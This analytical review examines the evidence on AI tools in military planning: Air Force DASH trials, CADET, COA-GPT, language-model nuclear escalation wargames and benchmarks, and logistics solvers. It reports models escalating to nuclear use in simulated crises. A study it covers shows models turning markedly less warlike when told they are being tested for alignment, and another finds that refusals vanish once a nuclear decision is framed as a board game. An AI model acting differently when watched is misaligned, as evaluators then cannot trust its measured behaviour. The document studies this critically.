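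The official figures come from Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The best tool reached 97%. Ohlund said that the software could generate a course of action in under a minute and that it was up to 90% faster than traditional methods. (Those two don't quite match, because 90% off 19 minutes leaves nearly two.)

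Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons to be careful with the comparison, including that the problems were unfamiliar to the participants. Most had trained for Air Force operations in the air, and they had one hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. Their 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how they would do at their normal work, though it may be a fair estimate for a war that surprised them. The software hadn't seen the scenarios before either.

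He also mentioned junior participants, including an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. But in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he described the group as a great mix of younger and more senior people. Inexperience probably explains only part of the low score, and a breakdown of scores by rank or years of service would show how much.

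The organisers deliberately put people under stress by constantly demanding immediate decisions. That is realistic for battle management but much less so for a staff with a day or two to write the order for reopening a port, so the gap between AI tools and human planners might well be smaller there.

Classification also weakened the human baseline. Participants normally work on classified networks with real performance data, but the companies' software couldn't run on those networks without months of security checks, so everyone used unclassified approximations. The human planners therefore lacked some of their usual tools. They also forgot or misremembered parts of the 20-page briefing, while the best software retained all of it. A searchable copy might have closed some of the gap without any AI.

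The most important caveat is probably that, before the timing started, the company whose tool scored 97% had standardised the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Part of the 97% therefore came from human work. In an actual operation, someone would have to repeat that work whenever the information changed, and Ohlund didn't say how long it took.

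The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so organisers introduced closed airfields and delays by hand. General Claude's example of a bad DASH-2 plan was about weather, so the improvement from DASH-2 to DASH-3 could partly reflect an easier test.

### What the Air Force left out

The published accounts of DASH-3 omit the numbers of participants and plans, the spread of scores, and the other tools' scores. They also don't explain what made a plan viable, who judged viability, or whether the graders knew which plans came from software.

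The number of plans matters because 97% could mean 29 out of 30 or 970 out of 1,000. With 29 out of 30, the tool's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99%. Reporting only the winner's score increases the role of luck. In a hypothetical case where all seven teams' tools had a true rate of 85% and each produced 30 plans, the best of the seven would score 97% or more about three times in ten by luck. Such luck is unlikely to account for the whole gap between software and people, since even 85% is far above 48%, but it could easily account for the difference between an excellent tool and a fairly good one.

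The grading rules could matter more than luck. If graders failed any plan that left out a supporting aircraft, many plans written in a hurry would fail because of omissions that people would have fixed in a second draft. Some researchers avoid graders by running each plan in a simulated battle, as with the planning system COA-GPT, but the result then depends on the simulation.

### The time it takes to check a plan

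General Claude concluded from DASH-2 that a person would have to make sure the software's plans were viable. None of the speed ratios clearly includes that work. If checking one plan took three minutes (a hypothetical figure), the software's ten plans would take 30 minutes to check, plus eight seconds to generate. People needed 16 minutes to write their three plans, so the software would be slower if the staff checked more than five of its plans.

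This comparison slightly understates the software's performance. The human planners' plans may need checking too, which would add nine minutes, for a total of 25. The software's user also gets ten checked plans instead of three. A staff that wants only three options could check just the software's top three, which takes nine minutes.

A commander in a hurry might want only one plan that works. If a share v of the software's plans are viable and a person checks them one at a time, the average time to find a good one is

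time = generation time + (checking time / v)

With v at 70%, that comes to about four and a half minutes. Raising v to 97% saves roughly another minute. Generating plans faster saves at most eight seconds, so at this point a company should work on accuracy or on making plans easier to check. Producing 6,000 solutions in an hour is also much less useful than it sounds, because checking them all would take 300 hours. Their value depends almost entirely on how well the software ranks them.

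### One step of thirteen

Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's own model of the process, as Breaking Defense reported. The time saved overall is

saving = (share of total time spent on the step) × (reduction in that step)

If each of the 13 steps took an hour, which is again an invented assumption, cutting the time for generating options by 90% would shorten planning from 13 hours to 12 hours and 6 minutes, a saving of about 7%. If generating options took half the total time, the saving would be 45%. The result therefore depends heavily on that step's share of the total time, which the Air Force hasn't published.

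DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) describes MASH, a May 2026 Air Force experiment that linked three tools from different companies to speed up several steps together. One categorised what was happening, the next matched forces to it, and the last generated courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and could now do five or six in that time.

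That amounts to a saving of about 80% per tasking. If all 13 steps took equal time, making three of them 90% faster would save only 21%. The three steps may take up most of the time, or a "tasking" may cover little else. The team had also had another week of practice. Sochia's estimate is one participant's impression, and Ohlund said that the data analysis was still under way. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that researchers at a further DASH, in July 2026, compared baseline runs with runs that used the companies' tools, but the release includes no figures.

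### Why beating a person is different from helping one

The 97% and 48% figures from DASH-3 compare software with people working without it. They do not measure uplift, which is the difference between how people perform with and without the software. Uplift can be much smaller or much larger than the gap between those two figures.

Suppose a planner receives one plan from the software and either accepts it or rejects it and writes another. Let m be the share of the software's plans that are viable and p the share of the planner's own. Let r be the share of good software plans that the planner wrongly rejects, and c the share of bad ones that the planner catches. Then

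P(final plan is viable) = m(1 − r + rp) + (1 − m)cp

The first part covers good software plans, which the planner either keeps or replaces. The second covers bad ones that the planner catches and replaces successfully. In the table below, p is 48%, the figure from DASH-3, and the numbers for the planners' habits are invented.

| Software alone | Planner accepts everything | Planner rejects one in five at random | Planner spots every flaw |
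|---|---|---|---|
| 48% viable | 48% | 48% | 73% |
| 97% viable | 97% | 87% | 98% |

In the top row, the software and the planner would tie in a direct comparison, but the uplift is 25 points for a planner who can tell good plans from bad and zero for one who can't. In DASH-1 and DASH-2, the software also made errors at about the human rate, so those results are compatible with a large improvement in quality or with none. In the bottom row, the software is so good that the planner mainly needs to avoid interfering, and one who distrusts it loses ten points.

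The formula uses the same chance of success for the planner on every problem. But problems the software fails to solve may also be harder for people, and in that case the gain from catching the software's errors would be smaller.

DASH-1's sevenfold figure measures uplift in speed because it compares crews with and without the tools, though the order of the runs may have affected it. DASH-2's final demonstrations also made the right comparison, between people alone and people using the software, but most of the published figures describe the software's output. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH-3, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Her remark is consistent with the 97% figure, since she was describing how complete a plan was and the 97% is the share of plans that passed. It suggests that users expected to finish the plans themselves.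 The viability of those finished plans would measure uplift in quality, but the Air Force hasn't released it.

### An older experiment with better controls

In the early 2000s, a team working with the US Army tested planners with and without software, in some respects more carefully than the Air Force appears to have done. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes CADET, a program that expanded a commander's sketch of an operation into a schedule of up to 500 actions. CADET used hand-written rules and scheduling algorithms, not a language model.

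The researchers took five brigade-sized scenarios from past Army exercises, along with the schedules that human staffs had written for them. A retired officer then used CADET to produce a schedule for each scenario and changed no more than 2–3% of the entries. Nine officers graded randomly assigned schedules without knowing where they came from, and no officer saw two from the same scenario. The researchers also made a disguised copy of every schedule, tidying the human ones to look machine-made and adding spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to CADET's.

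The CADET schedules took about 0.4 person-hours each, compared with about 16 for the human staffs. On a scale of 1 to 10, where 5 meant typical quality, the CADET schedules averaged 4.2 and the human ones 4.4. Kott and colleagues concluded that CADET saved time without any loss of quality. The speed difference is large enough to hold even though the 16 hours was an estimate from people familiar with similar exercises and the 0.4 hours left out the time to enter the commander's sketch. The claim about quality is weaker because, with nine officers grading four schedules each and a standard deviation of about 2, the true difference could be more than a point in either direction.

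Human schedules in their original style averaged 3.9, so the copies tidied as a disguise must have averaged about 4.9 to bring the overall human mean to 4.4. With so few grades, that one-point difference may be chance. But it is five times the difference between CADET and the human staffs, and if it is real, it came from spelling and layout. Software usually writes tidily, so graders in a test like DASH-3 could favour its plans for reasons unrelated to viability unless the organisers make the formats match.

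In a separate Army experiment that Kott and colleagues summarise, two teams of eight majors and lieutenant colonels did the same planning tasks, one by hand and one with a set of tools that included CADET. The team with the tools finished much faster, with plans of comparable quality. Measuring uplift requires this kind of comparison, in which experienced planners work through a complete planning cycle. However, there was only one team on each side, so the team with the tools could have been faster because it was stronger or better organised.

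### Language models in planning courses

Trials with language models have so far had weaker designs. In 2023, volunteers from Scale AI built a model called Hermes for a planning exercise at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes how students used it while designing a campaign to deter an opponent without fighting. The team loaded the model with doctrine, publicly available intelligence and academic work on deterrence, and trained the students to question its answers.

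Students asked about trade routes, elections, blockades and how a particular country uses its submarines. Hermes handled questions about doctrine well, but language models of the time tended to struggle with distances and counting, which supply plans depend on. The team recorded the students' questions and talked to them informally, but reported no scores and had no comparison group. Jensen taught at the school and Tadross worked for Scale AI, so neither was neutral, though they described the work as a pilot and only illustrative. The pilot is now useful mainly as a record of what planners chose to ask.

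A later trial of a commercial tool in a planning course, published in War on the Rocks, relied on surveys and usage records. Students used the tool most during mission analysis and less in later steps. Those who kept using it reported better answers, but students who got poor answers had presumably stopped using it. An experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, described in Small Wars Journal, was designed to test whether AI could match human staffs at mission analysis and whether AI "personas" could fill in for missing specialists. Testing the personas comes closer to measuring uplift.

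Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, call the effect of generative AI on human thinking and decision-making "unexplored". Three officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division wrote for the Modern War Institute about using AI tools throughout an exercise at a training centre in Louisiana. Their staff produced three complete operations orders in roughly 23 hours each. The Army's rule is that a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to its subordinate units, so 23 hours is acceptable only if the operation starts at least 69 hours after the task arrives.

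The officers say this is significantly faster than most brigade staffs manage. The staff wrote full orders under field conditions, so the work was much closer to operational planning than anything in DASH. But the officers were judging their own staff, and a staff that adopts new tools may already have been faster than average. The same staff's times from an earlier exercise without AI would be a better baseline than the Army average.

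## Wargames and simulated battles

A wargame can reveal flaws in a written plan because an opponent responds to it. In a game about a damaged port, for example, a model could command the force while another player controlled the fighters in the hills. After ten turns, the evaluator could check whether the first ship had docked.

That result measures skill. The same game could also measure inclination, such as whether the model shelled hill villages when it could have bargained with the fighters. A model that always bargains may be restrained, or it may be bad at opening ports. Most published games with language models test inclination, but readers sometimes take them as evidence of skill. For instance, Park and colleagues cite crisis games between model-run leaders when they suggest that language models may become important in automated decision support.

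In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), two invented countries compete for a resource called oranium by choosing a level of pressure from 0 to 10 each round. Only one country has nuclear weapons. If it chooses level 10, it launches them, destroys its opponent and wins the game with no possible retaliation. Launching is therefore always the best move under the rules, so a model that holds back has played badly, although most people would prefer an adviser that held back.

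### The first escalation games

Later studies have followed the design of *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which Rivera and colleagues had off-the-shelf models act as countries in simulated crises. They scored how far each model escalated over time and in different kinds of conflict, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which adapts the design to study legal risk and moral harm. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Models ran all the countries, so the games couldn't show whether people would have escalated less.

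*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues write only that they can be more aggressive. Both report that the models' choices shifted when the scenario changed. Developers have long since replaced the models in these two experiments, so the designs are now more useful than the scores.

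### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne ran the best-known recent games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced an intention. It then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options, described in words, that ran from surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a deadline written into the scenario.

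| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Deliberately chose all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of games, and the crisis escalated to threats of strategic attack in 76%. No model made a concession in any of roughly 650 moves, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of moves.

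The 95% figure produced alarming headlines, but it counts games, not decisions. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear strikes or anything more severe in at most 11% of its actions. The two figures are compatible. An average game lasted about 16 turns, or 32 moves, so if one move in ten were nuclear, the chance of at least one nuclear move in a game would be

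1 − 0.9³² ≈ 97%

This treats the moves as independent, which they weren't, but it shows how rare choices add up over a long game. The count by game is right for someone who can't tolerate a single nuclear strike, while the count by move is better for comparing how models behave from one decision to the next.

GPT-5.2 changed most between the two kinds of game. It usually held back and lost when there was no deadline, but escalated and usually won when there was one. Payne suggests that training on human feedback gave it a preference for restraint that the threat of certain defeat could override. The reversal in wins is weak evidence by itself, because chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about 6% of the time. The change in conduct is much clearer, since GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in about one in six of its open-ended appearances and in every game with a deadline.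 However, as Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which could have caused part of the change. Running each scenario with and without its deadline would separate the two effects.

### How the rules favoured escalation

Payne's appendix explains how a player wins. After each turn, territory moves towards whichever side chose the higher rung of the ladder, in proportion to the gap:

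gain in territory ∝ (own rung − opponent's rung)

Using nuclear weapons against conventional forces brings a further advantage, and a side that gains enough territory wins outright. Escalating also has drawbacks, because fighting wears down both sides' forces and the rules restrict strategic threats. But a model that offers a concession while its opponent attacks will lose territory that turn, even if the offer was sensible.

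The models may therefore have made no concessions partly because they had learned how to win. Payne didn't state the objective explicitly, but the models could see the outcome of every earlier turn. Reversing the territory rule, so that the more aggressive side lost ground, would help to separate skill from an inclination to escalate, because models that escalated only to win would then stop.

The game also included accidents, which had a 5–15% chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with one that was one to three rungs higher. The LessWrong essay counts 46 accidents across the 21 games. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars began with accidents, after GPT-5.2 had chosen less extreme actions. Payne reports this clearly, but also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach the top rung, which the model's own choices don't support. The essay adds that Claude may have avoided the top rung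 partly because it was luckier with accidents, which is plausible given how often Claude escalated to strategic threats.

Payne's descriptions of the models' personalities also need care. The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" and quotes it describing its unpredictability as a tool, in one case repeating the briefing's phrase about bravado. A footnote attributes another of these quotations to a game that Claude played against itself. Payne responds that each model played both leaders and kept its distinctive behaviour in either role. This is a reasonable defence of the differences in how far the models escalated, but the quotations seem to reflect the assigned roles more than the models' own personalities.

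Panda and Reddie (2026), two specialists in nuclear wargaming, argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that wargames exist to study human judgement, so games between models can't reveal how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They also think the models' escalation is unsurprising. They suggest, but haven't tested, that models learn from a skewed record, because the classic texts on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons.

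Panda and Reddie's objection is strong against using wargames played by models to forecast a war between human leaders, but much weaker against using them to find out how models behave, which Panda and Reddie accept as legitimate. They also misdescribe Payne's hypothesis about training on human feedback. They write that he blames this training for making models escalate, but his idea is that it makes them hold back until the pressure becomes too great.

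### Asking for one decision at a time

Full games are slow to run and hard to repeat. CSIS and Scale AI have instead built questionnaires, in which a model reads a short scenario and picks from a fixed list of actions. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2025) starts with 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void and must choose between accepting the existing border and rushing troops into the disputed area. Swapping countries in the scenarios produced 66,473 questions.

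Of the seven models tested, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. These differences don't show that any model gave worse advice, because the benchmark has no correct answers.

The same group's nuclear benchmark, published in August 2026, is more useful for measuring reliability. Jensen and colleagues expanded 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by varying the country and adding sentences that raise the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in a random order. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers.

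All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. DeepSeek gave a nuclear answer on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others for 42% of the escalation prompts, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from these prompts. A researcher who asked DeepSeek many questions once each would get a reasonable average, but a commander who asked a single question once might get advice that a second try would reverse. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose actual nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

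The country being advised affected the answers more than the added pressure did. Models picked a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, while the sentences that added pressure moved the rate by at most about eight points. The United States had the lowest rate of all nine countries, although in the 2025 benchmark models had tended to give it more escalatory advice than China or Russia. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models here were newer and the options were nuclear, but they are a reason not to treat a model's national bias as a single quantity. Some of the differences between countries may also be sensible, since Pakistan's real doctrine, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

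GPT-5.2 was tested in both this benchmark and Payne's games, with very different results. In the benchmark, every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its escalation answers. A player that used nuclear weapons on 2% of its turns would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games, but GPT-5.2 did so in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games. Counting by game rather than by answer therefore explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The rest may come from the rules on territory, the deadlines, or the difference between advising a government and playing its leader.

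### Telling a model that it is being tested

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, measured how adding one sentence to a scenario affected models' willingness to start a war. Twenty models played a national leader and rated their willingness from 0 to 100. The scenario listed five forecasts, each either low or high: the chance of success, support at home, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. The models rated all 32 combinations ten times, then repeated the process with "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

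Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview it dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. The forecast with the largest effect also changed, from the chance of success on 17 of the 20 models without the added sentence to civilian victims on 12 with it. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian victims did not clearly increase overall.

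Chupilkin told the models they were being tested, so the experiment doesn't show that they can recognize a test by themselves. The sentence that told them also hints at the kind of answer the tester would like, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that hint from the effect of mentioning a test. But an obviously artificial scenario might give a capable model the same information. If so, a published escalation score could be lower than the model's score would be in actual use.

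Wording can also have the opposite effect. The oranium researchers found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine models played when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic board game. A model may therefore make choices in a game that it would refuse to recommend to a real government. The language a model reasons in can matter too. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

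To test what a model is inclined to do, an evaluator needs several versions of the same decision, including one that looks as much like ordinary staff work as possible. The spread between versions is part of the result, so if a model scores 7 in one version and 27 in another, the average of 17 is not its true score.

### COA-GPT and plans that run in a simulator

Tests of skill need a way to decide whether a plan worked, and the US Army's research laboratory has used a computer game for this. *COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) describes a system that gives a language model excerpts from military doctrine in its prompt, along with the mission as text and images such as maps. The model proposes courses of action within seconds. The commander comments on them, the model revises them, and the commander approves one.

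Goecks tested the system in a version of the strategy game StarCraft II modified to represent a military scenario. He compared the system with an expert human and with reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by playing a game many times. Running the plans in the game removes the need for graders. It also tests the plans' details, because the game carries out errors such as sending a unit to the wrong bridge.

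But a simulator can only penalize mistakes that its rules cover. If trucks in a game never run out of fuel, leaving fuel out of a plan won't lower its score. In the port example, a simulator that tracked only fighting might give its top score to a plan that cleared the hills but left the barge in the channel. The comparison with an expert, like the headline figures from DASH-3, also doesn't measure uplift.

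The Army took COA-GPT to Project Convergence, its largest experimental exercise, at Fort Irwin in California in July 2026. Soldiers could draw on a shared map to show the software what they wanted, which should reduce misunderstandings of a commander's intent. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) gives the aim as cutting planning from days or hours to seconds, though "seconds" can only refer to the drafting. The article was published five days before the exercise ended and contains no measurements.

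### A 19% improvement against one opponent

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), at Zhengzhou University in China, published much more detailed results in *IFPV*, which splits planning among several AI agents. One proposes routes, another estimates each route's losses, time and chance of success, and a third combines them into a timed plan. A rule-based checker then sends back any errors to be fixed. The plan runs in a two-dimensional simulation in which aircraft attack a defended command centre.

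The paper's headline result is a 19.4% relative improvement in mission success, from 72% to 86%, over a model that writes the plan in one step. The paper also reports a 41.7% cut in "operational cost", meaning that the average number of aircraft lost fell from 2.28 to 1.33. Both results compare two ways of using AI, so they measure gains from elicitation, not uplift over human planners.

Both headline figures come from runs against a simple rule-based defender that the paper labels No_Brain. Huang and colleagues also built a tougher opponent by training a small language model to predict where the attacking aircraft would go. Against that opponent, their system succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 49% for plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next best. That lead is about two standard errors. The appendix gives 100 runs per test, but the planners apparently didn't all get the same number. The other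 planners' percentages are all consistent with 75 runs, but the system's 62% against No_Brain can't come from 75.

The choice of opponent had a large effect. The table gives the share of runs in which each planner's attack succeeded in the easier setting.

| Planner | Rule-based opponent | GLM-5 as opponent | Trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 100% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 53% | 44% |
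| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 7% | 67% | 4% |

GLM-5, a general-purpose language model, defended no better than the simple rules and often much worse. Some of GLM-5's figures appear to come from only a few runs, so the exact percentages aren't reliable. But an evaluator who used a general-purpose model as the enemy might conclude that Qwen's plans usually worked, although two other opponents stopped nearly all of them.

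The simulator counts a run as a success if the attackers destroy the command centre, whatever their losses, although a separate score counts losses and ammunition. Each run lasts at most 20 simulated seconds, and the attackers can't change their plan once it starts. The published rules cover movement, range, ammunition, hits and damage, but not supply, weather or civilians. The simulation therefore tests small-scale tactics, and doing very well in it doesn't show that a planner would be useful at the port.

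Huang and colleagues also compared three ways of judging seven plans: having a language model read them, having human experts read them, and simulating them. They conclude that reading plans can't replace simulating them. But the experts' ranking differed from the simulator's only in the order of the top two plans, which could equally be an argument for asking experts. The simulator's results are also hard to follow in places. One table ranks Plan 7 last because the attack failed under concentrated fire, while another gives it the highest success rate of the seven, 73%, against the same trained opponent. Unless the two tables number the plans differently, one of them must be misleading.

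### Games with people in them

Some games pit a model against human players. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), by NSI, an institute at George Mason University, ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers. NSI prompted the model to weigh strategic priorities, the influence of Russian institutions and the risk of escalation before each move. This probably made it a more disciplined opponent, but it also meant that the moves reflected NSI's theory of how Russia makes decisions. The game therefore can't show how ChatGPT would behave under a different prompt, or how Russia itself would act.

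The US Army War College's wargames are more relevant to skill. Wilcox and Metcalf report from these games that commercial models fail at abductive reasoning, which means working out the best explanation for incomplete evidence. For example, if the fighters near the port stop attacking convoys for two days, they might be short of rockets, negotiating, or moving towards the depot. A good intelligence officer would ask what else should be true in each case. Models that passed the same college's oral examination could still be poor at this. The finding also fits MA-Bench, where models did worst on points the planner had to infer. It is less certain to apply to newer models, or to a model working with an officer who supplies the missing explanations.

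The Army's Command and General Staff College has been more enthusiastic. Delaporte (2026), in *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement*, quotes an article reporting that AI helped students get more work done in a November 2025 wargame there and helped novice planners apply doctrine in more depth. The quoted passages give no scores but call for AI wargames to become the default in all the college's planning exercises from the 2026–27 academic year. The article also credits the Air Force's DASH experiments with cutting evaluation from several hours to a few minutes, although in the Air Force's published figures people needed less than 20 minutes.

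If the effect on novices is real, inexperienced planners may get the most uplift. A trial could test this by having novices and experienced officers plan with and without the model, then play each plan against the same opponent. It would also need to check whether the novices could spot bad advice, because Delaporte warns that less experienced users are particularly likely to rely on the software too much.

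GenWar, a project at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, uses language models mainly to create and review scenarios, which normally takes a great deal of staff time. Panda and Reddie recommend this sort of supporting role, in which models draft events, prepare answers to players' likely questions and search the notes afterwards for patterns, while people make the decisions. A model that does this well saves the organisers work but may not be able to plan a campaign. Success in the supporting role would have to be measured differently, for example by how many contradictions players find in a scenario.

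### How many games, and what to compare them with

Games between models cost much less than games with human players, so small samples are harder to justify. An evaluator needs about 55 games per player to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual significance level, the difference between a player that wins half its games and one that wins three quarters. Payne's models each played 12 games against rivals. Even 55 games would not be enough if they all repeated one scenario, because they would show only how the model handles that scenario. The nuclear benchmark deals with this by treating the scenario as the unit of analysis, so thousands of answers to a few dozen questions are not counted as independent evidence.

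Running more games doesn't show which decision is right. Nobody knows whether an actual opponent would have backed down after a threat in Payne's crises, and there has never been a nuclear war between states to compare them with. The obvious substitute for a right answer is the judgment of human experts, which Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting. They left experts out of the nuclear benchmark because experts disagree sharply, so a fair comparison would need a wide range of them. Measuring that disagreement would be useful. A model that changes its answer about a blockade from run to run may only be reflecting a hard question if twenty experts also split evenly over it. There is much more reason to worry about a model that recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when nineteen of the twenty experts reject it.

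## Logistics problems with checkable answers

Logistics is the easiest part of operational planning to score, because a computer can check most of a schedule without a panel of officers. Supply plans can be plainly wrong, unlike decisions in a nuclear crisis game. For example, a plan fails if it sends 500 tonnes of fuel from a depot that holds 400.

The first check is feasibility. At the damaged port, a program could reject any schedule that put twelve tonnes on a ten-tonne truck, sent one truck down two roads at once, or unloaded two ships at the only berth. If a schedule passes, the program can add up its cost and delay. One measure of delay is tonne-days, so 60 tonnes arriving two days late count as 120 tonne-days.

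Checking a schedule is also much easier than finding the best one. To find the best one, planners have long used solvers, which are programs that search for the cheapest or fastest plan within a set of limits. An evaluator can compare a model's answer with the solver's, whereas most of the wargames had no reference answer.

### Scoring a small transport plan

In an invented example, depots A and B hold 400 and 300 tonnes. Town X needs 350 tonnes and town Y needs 300. Moving a tonne costs 2 from A to X, 5 from A to Y, 4 from B to X and 3 from B to Y. If AX stands for the tonnes sent from A to X, and so on, the problem is to minimise

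2·AX + 5·AY + 4·BX + 3·BY

within these limits:

- AX + AY ≤ 400 (depot A's stock)
- BX + BY ≤ 300 (depot B's stock)
- AX + BX = 350 (what X needs)
- AY + BY = 300 (what Y needs)

No quantity can be negative. The cheapest plan sends 350 tonnes from A to X and 300 from B to Y, at a total cost of 1,600. Every tonne takes the cheapest road to its destination, so no plan can cost less.

Suppose a language model proposes AX 300, AY 100, BX 50 and BY 200. This plan is feasible and costs 1,900. Its optimality gap, meaning how much more it costs than the best plan, is

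gap = (1,900 − 1,600) / 1,600 = 18.75%

When a problem involves thousands of roads, a solver may not find the best plan in the time available. It can usually still prove a lower limit on what any plan would cost. An evaluator who compares the AI's plan with that limit may overstate how much more it costs than the best plan, but will not understate it.

### What happens when a road is cut

Now suppose an attack cuts the capacity of the road from B to Y to 150 tonnes, and nobody can change the plan in time. The cheapest plan leaves Y 150 tonnes short. The model's plan leaves it 50 tonnes short, because Y also receives 100 tonnes from A. The table compares these two plans (the first and fourth rows) with three others.

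| AX | AY | BX | BY | Cost | Gap | Shortage at Y after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 1,600 | 0% | 150 |
| 350 | 50 | 0 | 250 | 1,700 | 6.25% | 100 |
| 300 | 50 | 50 | 250 | 1,800 | 12.5% | 100 |
| 300 | 100 | 50 | 200 | 1,900 | 18.75% | 50 |
| 250 | 150 | 100 | 150 | 2,100 | 31.25% | 0 |

A test that scored only cost would rank the 1,800 plan above the model's. But the 1,800 plan is wasteful, since the 1,700 plan gives the same protection for less. The model's plan doesn't have this flaw, because no cheaper plan keeps the shortage down to 50 tonnes.

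The model may still have spread its loads by accident. An evaluator could check by posing the problem twice, once with a warning about the road from B to Y and once with a promise that every road is safe. A good planner would give up efficiency for protection only in the first version.

How much protection is worth buying depends on the chance of an attack, p, and the cost of each missing tonne, k. If the planner pays for the trucks whether or not they get through, sending one more tonne from A to Y is worthwhile when

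p × k > extra cost of that tonne

The extra cost is 2 per tonne for the first 50 tonnes and 4 per tonne for the next 100, because A's stock has run out and B must make up the difference at X. If a missing tonne costs 30, the planner should divert 50 tonnes once the chance of an attack passes about 7%, and all 150 once it passes about 13%. An evaluator can state this probability in the question, which makes the answer checkable but removes the judgement a real staff would have to make.

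A plan's robustness also depends on which road the opponent picks. If the attack closed the road from A to Y instead, the cheapest plan would lose nothing and the model's plan would lose 100 tonnes. A test of contested logistics should therefore run each plan against many possible disruptions and report the average and worst shortages.

Replanning needs a separate score. If news of the cut arrives before any truck leaves, a planner can switch to the 2,100 plan and supply both towns in full, whatever the original plan was. If it arrives after A's trucks have gone, the cheapest plan still has 50 tonnes at A, and sending them to Y leaves Y 100 tonnes short. The model's plan has emptied A, so Y stays 50 tonnes short. An evaluator could announce the cut partway through, list what has already moved, and compare the model's new plan with the best one still possible. A model that redirects trucks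 that have already arrived would fail the feasibility check.

### From a request to a solver and back

Language models don't have to do this arithmetic themselves. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model translates between a planner and a solver. The planner types a question in ordinary language. The system adds similar questions and their correct code as examples, and the model writes code for the new question. The solver runs the code, and the model puts the result into words. The company's data can stay on its own computers, because the model only needs to write the code that uses the data.

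For example, a planner might ask what would happen if the road from B to Y could carry only 150 tonnes. The model would add one constraint, BY ≤ 150. The solver would return the plan that costs 2,100, and the model would report that supplying both towns now costs 500 more and that half of Y's supplies should come from A.

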